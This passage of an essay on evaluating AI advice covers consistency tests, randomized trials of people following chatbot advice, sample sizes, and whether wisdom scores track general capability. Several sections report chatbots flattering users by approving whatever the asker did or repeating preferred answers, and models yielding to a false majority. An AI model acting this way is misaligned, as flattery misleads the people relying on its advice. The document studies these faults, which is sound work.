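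Ordinary users also vary their wording without meaning to. Researchers at Oxford had volunteers consult chatbots about invented medical cases, and CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes two who were given the same symptoms: a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. They described these in slightly different words, and a chatbot treated one as having a minor complaint and sent the other to the emergency room. With those symptoms, the difference in wording doesn't justify the first answer. A better adviser would have asked both volunteers questions until that difference no longer mattered.

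The third objection is that deciding which differences are irrelevant also takes judgment. Most people would agree that a patient's race shouldn't affect who gets treatment first, but many would disagree about whether having children to care for should. Lee and colleagues treat two "no" answers about the deer as a bias. But someone who believes that the decision is the friend's, and that she shouldn't interfere either way, can consistently answer "no" both times. Dentella and colleagues conclude that correcting a model's biases always involves choosing whose idea of good judgment to build in.

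This objection is right, but judging whether two questions are equivalent is usually much easier than judging which answer is wise. Two people checked all 240 of Zhang's scenarios for equivalence without needing to know whether any of the investments or treatments was a good idea. Raters who would disagree about whether the woman should resign can agree that a 60% chance of managing means a 40% chance of not managing. Researchers could keep the flip rate for uncontested changes like this one and report the contested ones separately.

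If the daughter's brother wrote to the chatbot himself, he would tell a different story. He might explain that their father used to hit him, or that he has only $50 left each month after rent and childcare. An adviser who heard this and still told him to send $600 a month would be consistent with the advice to his sister, but wrong. Differences in the answers are a fault only if both versions contain the same facts. Researchers can ensure this by writing both versions from one list of facts and changing only who is speaking.

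Even then, the advice needn't match word for word. The model might tell the daughter not to count on her brother's money and tell the brother that he ought to offer some. These are compatible, but a program that sorts answers into "brother should pay" and "brother needn't pay" could count them as contradictory. It would be a failure if the model told her that $600 a month was his fair share and told him that he owed nothing. Each sibling would then go into the same phone call believing that a neutral adviser had taken their side. This failure is likely, because Cheng and colleagues found that models often approve of whatever the person asking has done. Consistency is necessary here because the two of them need an answer they can both accept.

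### Consistent bad advice

A model can pass all of these tests and still give bad advice. Suppose it follows the rule that daughters should look after their fathers, and so advises the woman to resign. It will give this advice in English and Spanish, whichever option comes first, and whether she or her brother describes the problem. If she has already handed in her notice, it will advise her not to withdraw it. Its flip rate will be zero, even though it has ignored her savings, the unpaid leave and what her father said before his stroke.

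Vague advice can also pass. The chatbot could send the brother the consoling answer with "sister" in place of "brother". Neither version contains an explicit verdict, so a researcher who compared verdicts would find no flip.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer ten times running to about 100 of Cicek's 719 hypotheses. Most of its errors came from a tendency to call claims true, and it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes their checks on opposites and rewording. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove inconsistencies on a particular check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate.

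Passing one consistency check doesn't imply passing another. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering. Large errors on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, while large disagreements between rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a model on a few checks could likewise make it worse on others.

Changing a fact that should change the advice exposes the crudest rules. The rule about daughters would produce the same advice even if the woman's father begged her not to resign. Testers must judge which facts matter and how they should change the advice, but this again takes less judgment than deciding the whole case.

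Other bad rules respond to facts. Suppose a model always recommends whichever option would leave the woman with the most money after five years. It would tell her to keep her job, and would change its advice if her pay fell or the cost of care rose far enough. Rewording the question would not change its advice, no bettor could profit from its forecasts, and it would tell the brother the same thing as the sister. But it would give no weight to her father's fear of strangers. A researcher would notice this only if she varied how frightened the father was, which she would do only if she already thought his fear should count.

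## What happens to people who follow AI advice

Researchers can rate advice, score forecasts and reword questions without anyone acting on what a model recommends. But the woman in the caregiving case has to decide whether to follow the advice, and her family will live with the result. To measure such results, several research teams have run randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to get either AI advice or something else. The groups should then be alike on average in money, health and good sense, so the advice probably caused any clear difference between them afterwards.

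### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the kind of personal advice that people often ask chatbots for. In its trial, 2,302 UK adults each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem of their own with health, work or relationships, while a control group of about one in nine talked about a hobby or interest.

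Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The researchers also used GPT-4o to grade the conversations, and the rate was still above 60% for advice it had classed as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to undo and slow to carry out. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its advice, because GPT-4o makes suggestions about hobbies too. These are self-reports, and people may exaggerate how far they acted on a conversation when researchers ask. People don't accept all AI advice, and *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

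Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep, into one well-being score. Scores rose right after the conversation but were roughly back to their starting level by the follow-up. The temporary rise was larger in the control group, which chatted about hobbies, so it isn't evidence that the advice helped. People probably feel worse after 20 minutes on a personal problem than after 20 minutes on a hobby. At the follow-up, the group that got personal advice scored 0.02 lower than the control group (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so personal advice probably had at most a tiny lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether that did people more good than not talking to it.

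Half of the people who discussed a problem talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their questionnaire answers and personal details. They followed its advice slightly more often than people whose model lacked this information (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. This weakly supports the idea that fitting advice to a person's circumstances matters, but these people still did no better than the control group.

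People who said they had followed advice on a personal problem also improved more than people who hadn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because the gap was larger (0.17) in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives are probably more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Participants were randomly assigned a topic but chose whether to follow the advice, so only the comparison between whole groups is a fair test.

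The institute has since repeated the trial on a larger scale. According to *AIに人生相談した結果？* ("What happened when people asked AI for life advice?"), a 2026 article on a Japanese website, the August 2026 version of the paper covers 6,474 people and adds two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 75% and 79% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group. None of the three models produced a lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Gemini 3 Pro is much more capable than GPT-4o, so either its advice on personal problems was no better, or better advice makes no detectable difference to how people feel two to three weeks later.

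### Medical scenarios

In the Oxford trial in which two volunteers got different advice about the same headache, the researchers chose an outcome that they could mark as soon as a participant answered. The trial appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios that doctors had helped to write, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as call an ambulance or treat the problem at home. Some consulted a chatbot, while the control group used whatever they would normally use, mainly Google. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters report, gives these results:

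| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. According to mindbodygreen's *Millions Turn to AI for Health Advice*, they identified the condition less often.

CNA reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. The missing details would probably have pointed the model to gallstones. Andrew Bean, the paper's lead author, argues that chatbots should ask for such details, as doctors do. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier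 version, though that figure comes from the company's own data.

A test that gives a model every relevant fact therefore overestimates how much the model will help a person who doesn't know which facts matter. Most tests of wise judgment have this problem too, since researchers usually write the dilemma out in full. Even on their own, the models chose the right course of action in little more than half of the cases, so communication was not the only problem. Deciding what to do is also closer to wise judgment than naming a disease is.

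The trial compared people's decisions about invented patients with the answers of a panel of doctors. It shows whether a chatbot helps people choose what doctors would choose, but not what happens to a sick person who takes the advice.

### Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI advice affected people's businesses. The researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops, and gave half of them a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions. The control group got a standard business guide, which also prompted owners to think about their business and gave them a similar reason to report better figures to please the researchers. Without the guide, a gain in the AI group might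 have come from either of these effects rather than from the advice.

Otis and colleagues combined revenue and profits into one index. Over the two months after the owners got access, the adviser raised it by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. That is consistent with no effect or a modest gain. As they had planned in advance, they then looked separately at owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median before the trial:

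| Earlier performance | Effect on the index (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Rough effect on revenue and profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the interval for the gain includes zero. The difference between the two effects is also better established than the gain.

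The researchers have changed their explanation of this difference. The 2024 draft suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the difference to which advice owners chose to implement, since neither their questions nor the AI's answers seemed to explain it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers write that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and spend more on advertising, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

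They conclude that AI advice amplifies the user's own judgment. This is plausible, but the suggestions each owner acted on weren't randomly assigned, and stronger owners may also have had more cash to try things with. Either way, a rater who read the transcripts would probably have scored the advice to stronger and weaker owners about equally, although it seems to have helped the stronger owners and harmed the weaker ones. A wise adviser would consider who is asking, and might not include "lower your prices" among five suggestions to an owner with a thin margin.

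### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond to wrong AI advice. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

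When no money was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with access to it. Their average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, again with no money at stake. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI, but only 6% when they could consult it. Since people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have missed questions whose answers they knew or could have guessed.

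People were more careful when money was at stake, but they still lost money on average. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and some participants won or lost ten cents on each question they answered. Among these participants, people without the AI got 27% of the questions right and 34% wrong, and declined to answer 39%. People with the AI got 14% right and 79% wrong, and declined 7%. Over six questions, that is an average loss of about 4 cents without the AI and 39 cents with it.

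These figures come from film trivia on which the model was bound to fail, so they don't show how often chatbots mislead people. It is sensible to decline less often when advice is usually right, and nobody has tested whether people would do so to the same extent. The experiments still give a reason to care about calibration. If a model can't reliably answer whether the county must keep the woman's job open while she is on leave, a confident yes may stop her wondering. An "I don't know" would make her more likely to ask her personnel office.

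### Longer trials from 2026

Some recent trials follow repeated use over weeks, though most measure the effects of talking to a chatbot rather than of following its advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,400 Americans. A control group used no chatbot, and the other participants had 12 conversations about personal problems with one that flattered them, challenged them or stayed neutral. The finding in its title extends Cheng and colleagues' earlier result that flattering advice makes people less willing to make amends.

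Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked other people for help instead. The statistical evidence for the effect on loneliness is modest, but the result suggests a harm that rating a single answer cannot detect. The woman could, for example, get a sound plan from a chatbot and therefore never phone the colleague who looked after her own mother.

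How much people use a chatbot can be a misleading variable. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people that varied whether they typed or spoke to a chatbot and what they talked about. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that these assigned differences had no significant effect in the updated report, while people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more.

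*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial of career advice in which participants reflected on their careers for four days, either by talking with GPT-4o or by writing in a journal. Those who used GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans. Whether that is a good result depends on the plans. Doubt might be very useful, for example, to a student who was drifting into law because her parents expected it.

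### Choosing the result that counts

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a hospital trial in China that randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot often warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Patients' treatment shifted in the same direction, and those with access followed their doctors' instructions less and were less satisfied. Someone judging by satisfaction would call the chatbot harmful, but someone judging by unnecessary antibiotics might call it helpful, because every course makes resistant bacteria slightly more likely and the trial didn't include the people who later catch them.

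Most trials measure outcomes only for the person who got the advice. The Kenyan index covers the owner's revenue and profits, so it would count customers taken from the shop next door as a gain. In the caregiving case, the woman might report a year later that she is content, while her father is frightened every morning and her brother has borrowed money to pay his share.

The comparison group also affects what a result means. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng En Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial in which users of a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. They get no attention while waiting and may put off seeking help elsewhere, so almost any supportive contact can look effective by comparison. Luettgau and colleagues compared personal advice with a pleasant conversation, which is a much harder test.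 Neither design compares good advice with bad advice, the comparison that matters most for measuring judgment.

### Good decisions that end badly

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a decision was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, including how each had turned out. The students had all the relevant information that the decision maker had. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, though those who were asked said the outcome shouldn't matter.

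Suppose sound advice gives a family a 70% chance of a good year and poor advice gives it a 50% chance. If one family follows the sound advice and another follows the poor advice, the second family will do better in 15% of cases (0.5 × 0.3), and the two will do equally well in 50%. Someone who judged the advisers by comparing two families would identify the better adviser only 35% of the time.

Outcomes can be even more misleading for investment advice, because advice to take more risk can look shrewd in a year when share prices rise. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing a pension portfolio, participants responded strongly to a recommendation from a general-purpose AI. The recommendation mainly changed how much risk they took, and did not robustly improve performance once the researchers allowed for that risk.

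Longer follow-up makes a trial's results more meaningful but less useful, because the model may be out of use by the time they arrive. Resigning at 47 may reduce the woman's pension when she is 80, decades after the developer has withdrawn the model being tested. GPT-4, which advised the Kenyan owners in 2023, already has several successors. Researchers can use early results as substitutes, but these may favor the wrong choice. Three weeks after resigning, the woman might feel relieved, while if she had kept her job she might be exhausted from arranging care. By the end of the year, she might have been better off keeping the job.

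### How many people a trial needs

Luck averages out in a large enough group. How large depends on how big an effect the researcher wants to detect. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of size d in 80% of cases. For a difference of 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

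The last column of this table shows what each difference would mean for two people picked at random, one from each group.

| Difference (standard deviations) | People per group | Chance that the person from the better group does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 393 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 51% |

Advice can matter a great deal and still produce an average difference of only 0.1 standard deviations, because many people ignore it and others would have done the same thing anyway. If better advice changes what one woman in five does and improves her year by half a standard deviation, the average improvement is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. If it changes what one in ten does, the average is 0.05, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it.

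Measuring people before the advice as well as afterwards reduces the number of people a trial needs. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, a trial that adjusts for the earlier score needs only 51% as many people (1 − 0.7²), or about 800 per group to detect a difference of 0.1. This helps explain how Luettgau and colleagues got a narrow interval with only about 250 people in their control group. The method works for mood, which researchers can measure beforehand, but less well for results such as whether a woman has kept her job, since all the women have one at the start.

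### A trial for families like hers

Suppose a charity for carers recruits women who are thinking of resigning from their jobs to care for a parent about to come home after a stroke. Each woman first writes down what she plans to do and ranks what matters most to her. Researchers then randomly assign her to one of three groups. The first talks to a model that scores high on tests of wisdom, the second talks to a model that scores lower, and the third gets a leaflet on unpaid leave, benefits and the cost of care. The researchers also ask her parent and any siblings to take part. They publish in advance which results they will count, and interview everyone after three months, one year and five years.

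The researchers could not ethically give a woman advice they thought was bad, so no participant would get the consoling answer telling her to listen to her heart. Luettgau and colleagues likewise had a program check every message from GPT-4o and replace any that looked harmful. Because both models' advice would have to be acceptable, the difference between them would be smaller and harder to detect. To have 1,570 women left in each group after losing one in five by the end of the first year, the charity would need to recruit about 5,900.

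This trial could show whether women who talked to the high-scoring model were better off on average a year later. It could also show how the advice worked, for example by making women more likely to ask for leave or to wait for the three-month assessment before deciding. The Kenyan results are a reason to check whether the advice helped women with savings and harmed women without them, but the researchers would need still more participants to do that reliably.

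The leaflet tests whether information alone could explain any success. In the caregiving case, the most useful advice is probably to ask about unpaid leave, which could be printed in a leaflet for everyone. If women with the leaflet did as well as those who talked to the high-scoring model, the model's skill in weighing viewpoints would have added no measurable benefit beyond a list of facts. If the women who used the model did better, part of their advantage might still come from how patiently it explained things or how often they went back to it.

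The trial would also be weak evidence that the wisdom tests predict results, because the two models would differ in many ways besides their test scores. A better trial would compare ten models with a wide range of scores, but it would need 15,700 participants and would still give only ten data points for judging whether scores and results are correlated. None of these trials could show whether a particular woman got wise advice, because nobody would know how her year would have gone without it.

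Suppose that after a year 80% of the women who talked to one model still have their jobs, and 55% of their parents say they feel safe at home. For the other model, both figures are 70%. The researchers could judge each woman's result by how she ranked the two outcomes before the trial, which seems fairer than using their own ranking. But a father who ranked feeling safe first would judge the same result differently.

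## Whether wisdom scores measure more than general capability

If the charity's trial found that women fared better after talking to the model that scored higher on wisdom tests, general capability alone might explain the result, because that model would probably also know more about strokes, arithmetic and employment law. A wisdom test therefore needs discriminant validity, meaning that it measures something ordinary benchmarks don't. If its scores only track theirs, a developer who wants a wiser model can ignore the test and build a more capable model.

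### The common capability factor

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Researchers can summarize this pattern by giving each model a capability score. They test many models on the same benchmarks, put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns to have the same average and spread. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its rescaled results, with the weights chosen to make the scores vary most from model to model. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If the benchmarks all ranked the models alike, the capability scores would reproduce most of the table.

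Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) calculated a capability score for 26 chat models from their results on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as logic, medicine and school mathematics. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in those results.

Studies with other sets of models have found much the same. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) reports 79.4% for a set of frontier models, and its comparison with random data found only one factor stronger than chance would produce.

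*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for 90% of the variation, but it used only 19 models and five benchmarks. Small tables tend to inflate this share. Even if the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variation with five benchmarks and at least 8% with twelve.

The general capability factor covers only the benchmarks used to compute it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, examined the tests that developers published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and concluded that these tests badly under-represent metacognition, social reasoning and emotional intelligence. If a wisdom score correlates weakly with the capability score, the wisdom test may measure something new about the models, or the capability benchmarks may just be narrow.

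### Safety benchmarks in 2024

Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety really measure capability. They adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then correlated the models' ranking on each benchmark with their ranking on capability. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

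Several of their benchmarks resemble the proxies for wise judgment:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Model judges like its answers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers in blind comparisons | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

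The more capable models recognized moral norms better, but they flattered users more and behaved worse in the games. A wisdom test that mainly rewards knowledge of life, such as the factual part of the Berlin procedure, would probably track capability, as ETHICS does. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction between knowledge and behavior without measuring it, because plausible arguments about which benchmarks would track capability often turned out wrong.

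They found the same contrast within BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some questions include enough information to answer them, and scores on these had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Others leave out the deciding fact, so a model should say that it can't tell, and on these the correlation was −0.37. Admitting ignorance is much closer to wisdom than answering a clear question, and it did not improve with capability in these models.

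Sycophancy still isn't independent of capability, though. At a correlation of −0.67, a model's capability rank accounts for about 45% of the variation in its sycophancy rank, as much as it would at +0.67. The negative sign shows that larger models won't lose the fault by themselves. But all of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and developers can train against flattery, so the sign may have changed.

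### Wisdom and intelligence in people

In people, wisdom and intelligence are weakly correlated. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, combined 56 correlations from 17 samples and found an average of 0.115, which was the same in published and unpublished studies.

| Type of wisdom measure | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaires | 0.03 |
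| All performance tests | 0.15 |
| Berlin procedure | 0.22 |
| Grossmann's letters and news reports | 0.05 |

Only the figures for performance tests as a whole and for the Berlin procedure are statistically distinguishable from zero. Wisdom also correlated more with what people have learned, such as vocabulary (0.21), than with abilities such as abstract reasoning and processing speed (0.07). Both results fit the Berlin group's view of wisdom as a kind of knowledge.

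Even the Berlin score has a correlation of only 0.22 with intelligence, which means they share about 5% of their variation. Measurement error lowers such figures, but not enough to change the conclusion. If both tests had a reliability of 0.7, the true correlation would be 0.22 / 0.7, or about 0.31, and the shared variation would be about 10%.

*The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) proposes a model in which concern for others, openness to exploring and control of one's emotions determine how far knowledge and reflection lead to wise behaviour. This could explain why the measures differ, since a test that requires only knowledge would correlate more with intelligence than one that also requires the other qualities.

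The overlap could still be large in language models. Two equally intelligent people may have led very different lives, and one may have learned more from hers. Models, however, get their knowledge of life and their skill at mathematics from the same training, and developers improve both by using more computing power and text. Among the base models that Ren and colleagues tested, which had no chatbot training, capability and computing power correlated at 0.965.

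### When a wisdom score adds something

Partial correlation measures how well one score predicts a result after accounting for another score. Suppose a researcher knows how well people were doing a year after taking advice from each of many models. Across the models, wisdom scores have a correlation of 0.6 with these outcomes, and capability scores have a correlation of 0.65.

She uses capability to predict both the wisdom scores and the outcomes, and subtracts the predictions. The first set of leftovers shows which models scored higher on wisdom than their capability would suggest, and the second shows which gave better results than their capability would suggest. The correlation between the two sets is the partial correlation:

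r = (r<sub>wo</sub> − r<sub>co</sub> × r<sub>wc</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>co</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>wc</sub>²))

The correlation between wisdom scores and outcomes, r<sub>wo</sub>, is 0.6, and the correlation between capability scores and outcomes, r<sub>co</sub>, is 0.65. The result depends on r<sub>wc</sub>, the correlation between wisdom and capability scores.

| Wisdom and capability scores correlate at | Partial correlation | Variation in outcomes explained by capability alone | Explained by both scores |
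|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.015 / 0.331 = 0.05 | 42% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.275 / 0.658 = 0.42 | 42% | 52% |

In the first case the wisdom score adds about a tenth of a percentage point, and the researcher could have skipped the test. In the second it adds ten points. The score's correlation with outcomes is 0.6 in both cases, so she can't tell from that figure alone which case she is in.

The figures are invented, because trials of AI advice have tested at most a few models each. A correlation of 0.6 is also generous. According to Dong and colleagues, people's scores on performance tests of wisdom correlate at only 0.08 with happiness and life satisfaction, and at 0.11 with a broader kind of well-being that covers personal growth and how well people have adjusted to their lives.

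Noise in the capability score can make a wisdom score seem to measure more than capability when it doesn't. Suppose that a wisdom test measures only capability, and that the wisdom score, the capability score and the outcomes each correlate at 0.8 with true capability, with unrelated errors. Each pair then correlates at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The partial correlation between the wisdom score and the outcomes, controlling for the capability score, is (0.64 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 0.39. The wisdom score seems to add a lot, but a second capability test of the same accuracy would add just as much.

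The researcher can guard against this by building her capability score from many benchmarks, which averages out their errors. She can also hold back one ordinary benchmark and see how much it adds to the rest. The wisdom score has to add more than that benchmark does.

### Calibration, forecasting, consistency and ratings

Whether calibration scores measure more than general capability depends on the formula. Ren and colleagues compared calibration scores with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy across chat models. Root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles expected calibration error but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20 with test accuracy.

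The Brier score partly measures how often a model is right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Ranking models by Brier score would make the first look like a better judge of its own limits, even though it only knows more. Chat models were worse calibrated than base models, by 11.5% on average, so calibration doesn't automatically improve when a developer turns a model into a chatbot.

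Forecasting accuracy probably follows capability closely, since tests usually score it with the Brier score or something similar. The evidence so far is mostly that the bots in Metaculus's tournaments nearly caught up with the professional forecasters between 2025 and 2026, as the underlying models improved. But the bots' developers also gave them better search tools and combined several models, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of model capability.

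ForecastBench allows a cleaner check because its organizers give many models the same questions. A researcher could correlate the models' forecasting scores with their capability scores, using only the runs in which the models couldn't see the market price and copy it. The check might still be inconclusive, because the baseline models did barely better in those runs than they would have by always answering 50%, which leaves little variation in their scores to explain.

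A test of consistency under rewording can end up measuring accuracy instead. Ren and colleagues included AdvGLUE, which adds typos and paraphrases to ordinary language questions and counts correct answers. It correlated with capability at 0.66, and the original questions correlated at 0.62, so the rewording made no real difference to what the test measured. A flip rate, which counts changed verdicts instead of wrong ones, might do better, though Paleka and colleagues noted that better forecasting models also tend to be more consistent.

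Across Ren and colleagues' 26 models, ratings of general answers rose with capability, but Kumar's raters scored GPT-4o's advice slightly above that of GPT-5, which does better on general benchmarks. These findings can both be true, because raters can easily tell that a very weak model's answer is worse, while two strong models may both give sensible advice, so that tone decides which scores higher. A single pair of models is also weak evidence about a correlation.

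### Judging an argument and changing one's mind

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model gives way to other views for good reasons, which is a large part of perspectival metacognition. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 35 models with 130 problems, such as medical diagnoses and faults in computer systems. They designed 100 of the problems to have no single right answer.

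A model first analysed each problem alone and stated its confidence in five claims. It then reviewed its analysis using three questions, one of which asked for the strongest argument against the claim it was most confident in. Finally, it saw its first analysis again, along with eight other models' answers and a summary of the majority view. The last two steps distinguish models that reconsider their analysis from those that adopt the majority view.

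Abtahi and colleagues' main claim is that larger models are better at evaluation, which is assessing the quality of reasoning, but not at control, which is adjusting their own views and resisting unjustified pressure. If so, control would be something a wisdom test could add to ordinary benchmarks. Their own scores for OpenAI's models, listed here from the smallest GPT-4.1 to the newest model, don't support the claim:

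| Model | Evaluation | Control | Reflective updating | Social robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 53.7 | 57.2 |

The control and evaluation scores both rise at every step. In Google's Gemma family, both rise with size up to the 27-billion-parameter model, then fall in a newer, slightly larger one.

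The last two columns show no such rise. Fixed rules produce the whole reflective updating score and 85% of the social robustness score, for example by checking whether a model changed its confidence in proportion to the disagreement. Model judges produce the evaluation and control scores. The split in the benchmark is therefore between how model judges rate a model's reasoning and what the model does with its stated beliefs.

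Larger models may write better about changing their minds without being any better at it. The consoling answer to the woman in the caregiving case similarly talks about uncertainty and then ignores it. But the rule-based scores may also not be sensitive enough to show a difference. Among the 34 models that finished every problem, reflective updating scores ranged only from 49.9 to 60.3, while a score that rests largely on judges' opinions of how well models explained themselves ranged from 42.9 to 78.9. A score that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything unless it is very precise. Where a problem had no right answer, the rules measured updating partly against the majority view of 28 mid-sized models, which may be a poor standard.

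The review step raises another doubt, because models that revise nearly every claim on request are probably complying more than reflecting. In one check, five models revised 37% of their claims when told generally to review their work, and 96% when given the three questions.

The judges' scores also contain a general factor of their own, which accounts for 80% of the variation between models. To remove it, Abtahi and colleagues subtracted each model's average from its scores, which shows what each model is relatively good at. The correlation between the four abilities then fell to −0.32, and they describe the resulting profiles as distinct. But the subtraction alone would produce a figure like this. Each model's adjusted scores must add up to zero, so they can't all be high together, and four abilities with equally spread adjusted scores will correlate at −0.33 on average, whatever the models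 are like.

A smaller follow-up with 11 models is more promising. Abtahi and colleagues reversed the figures showing how confident the majority was and left the other models' arguments unchanged. The scores of Mistral Small 3.1 and the small Qwen3-8B moved by 11.6 and 7.3 points, which suggests that they had been following the figures. GPT-4.1 Nano moved by only 1.5 points, although it was the smallest OpenAI model in the main test. With 11 hand-picked models, this is only a hint that resistance to a false majority is separate from capability. Such resistance matters for advice. If the woman told a chatbot that seven of her eight relatives thought she should resign, a wise one would ask for their reasons.

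### Few models, related models and long answers

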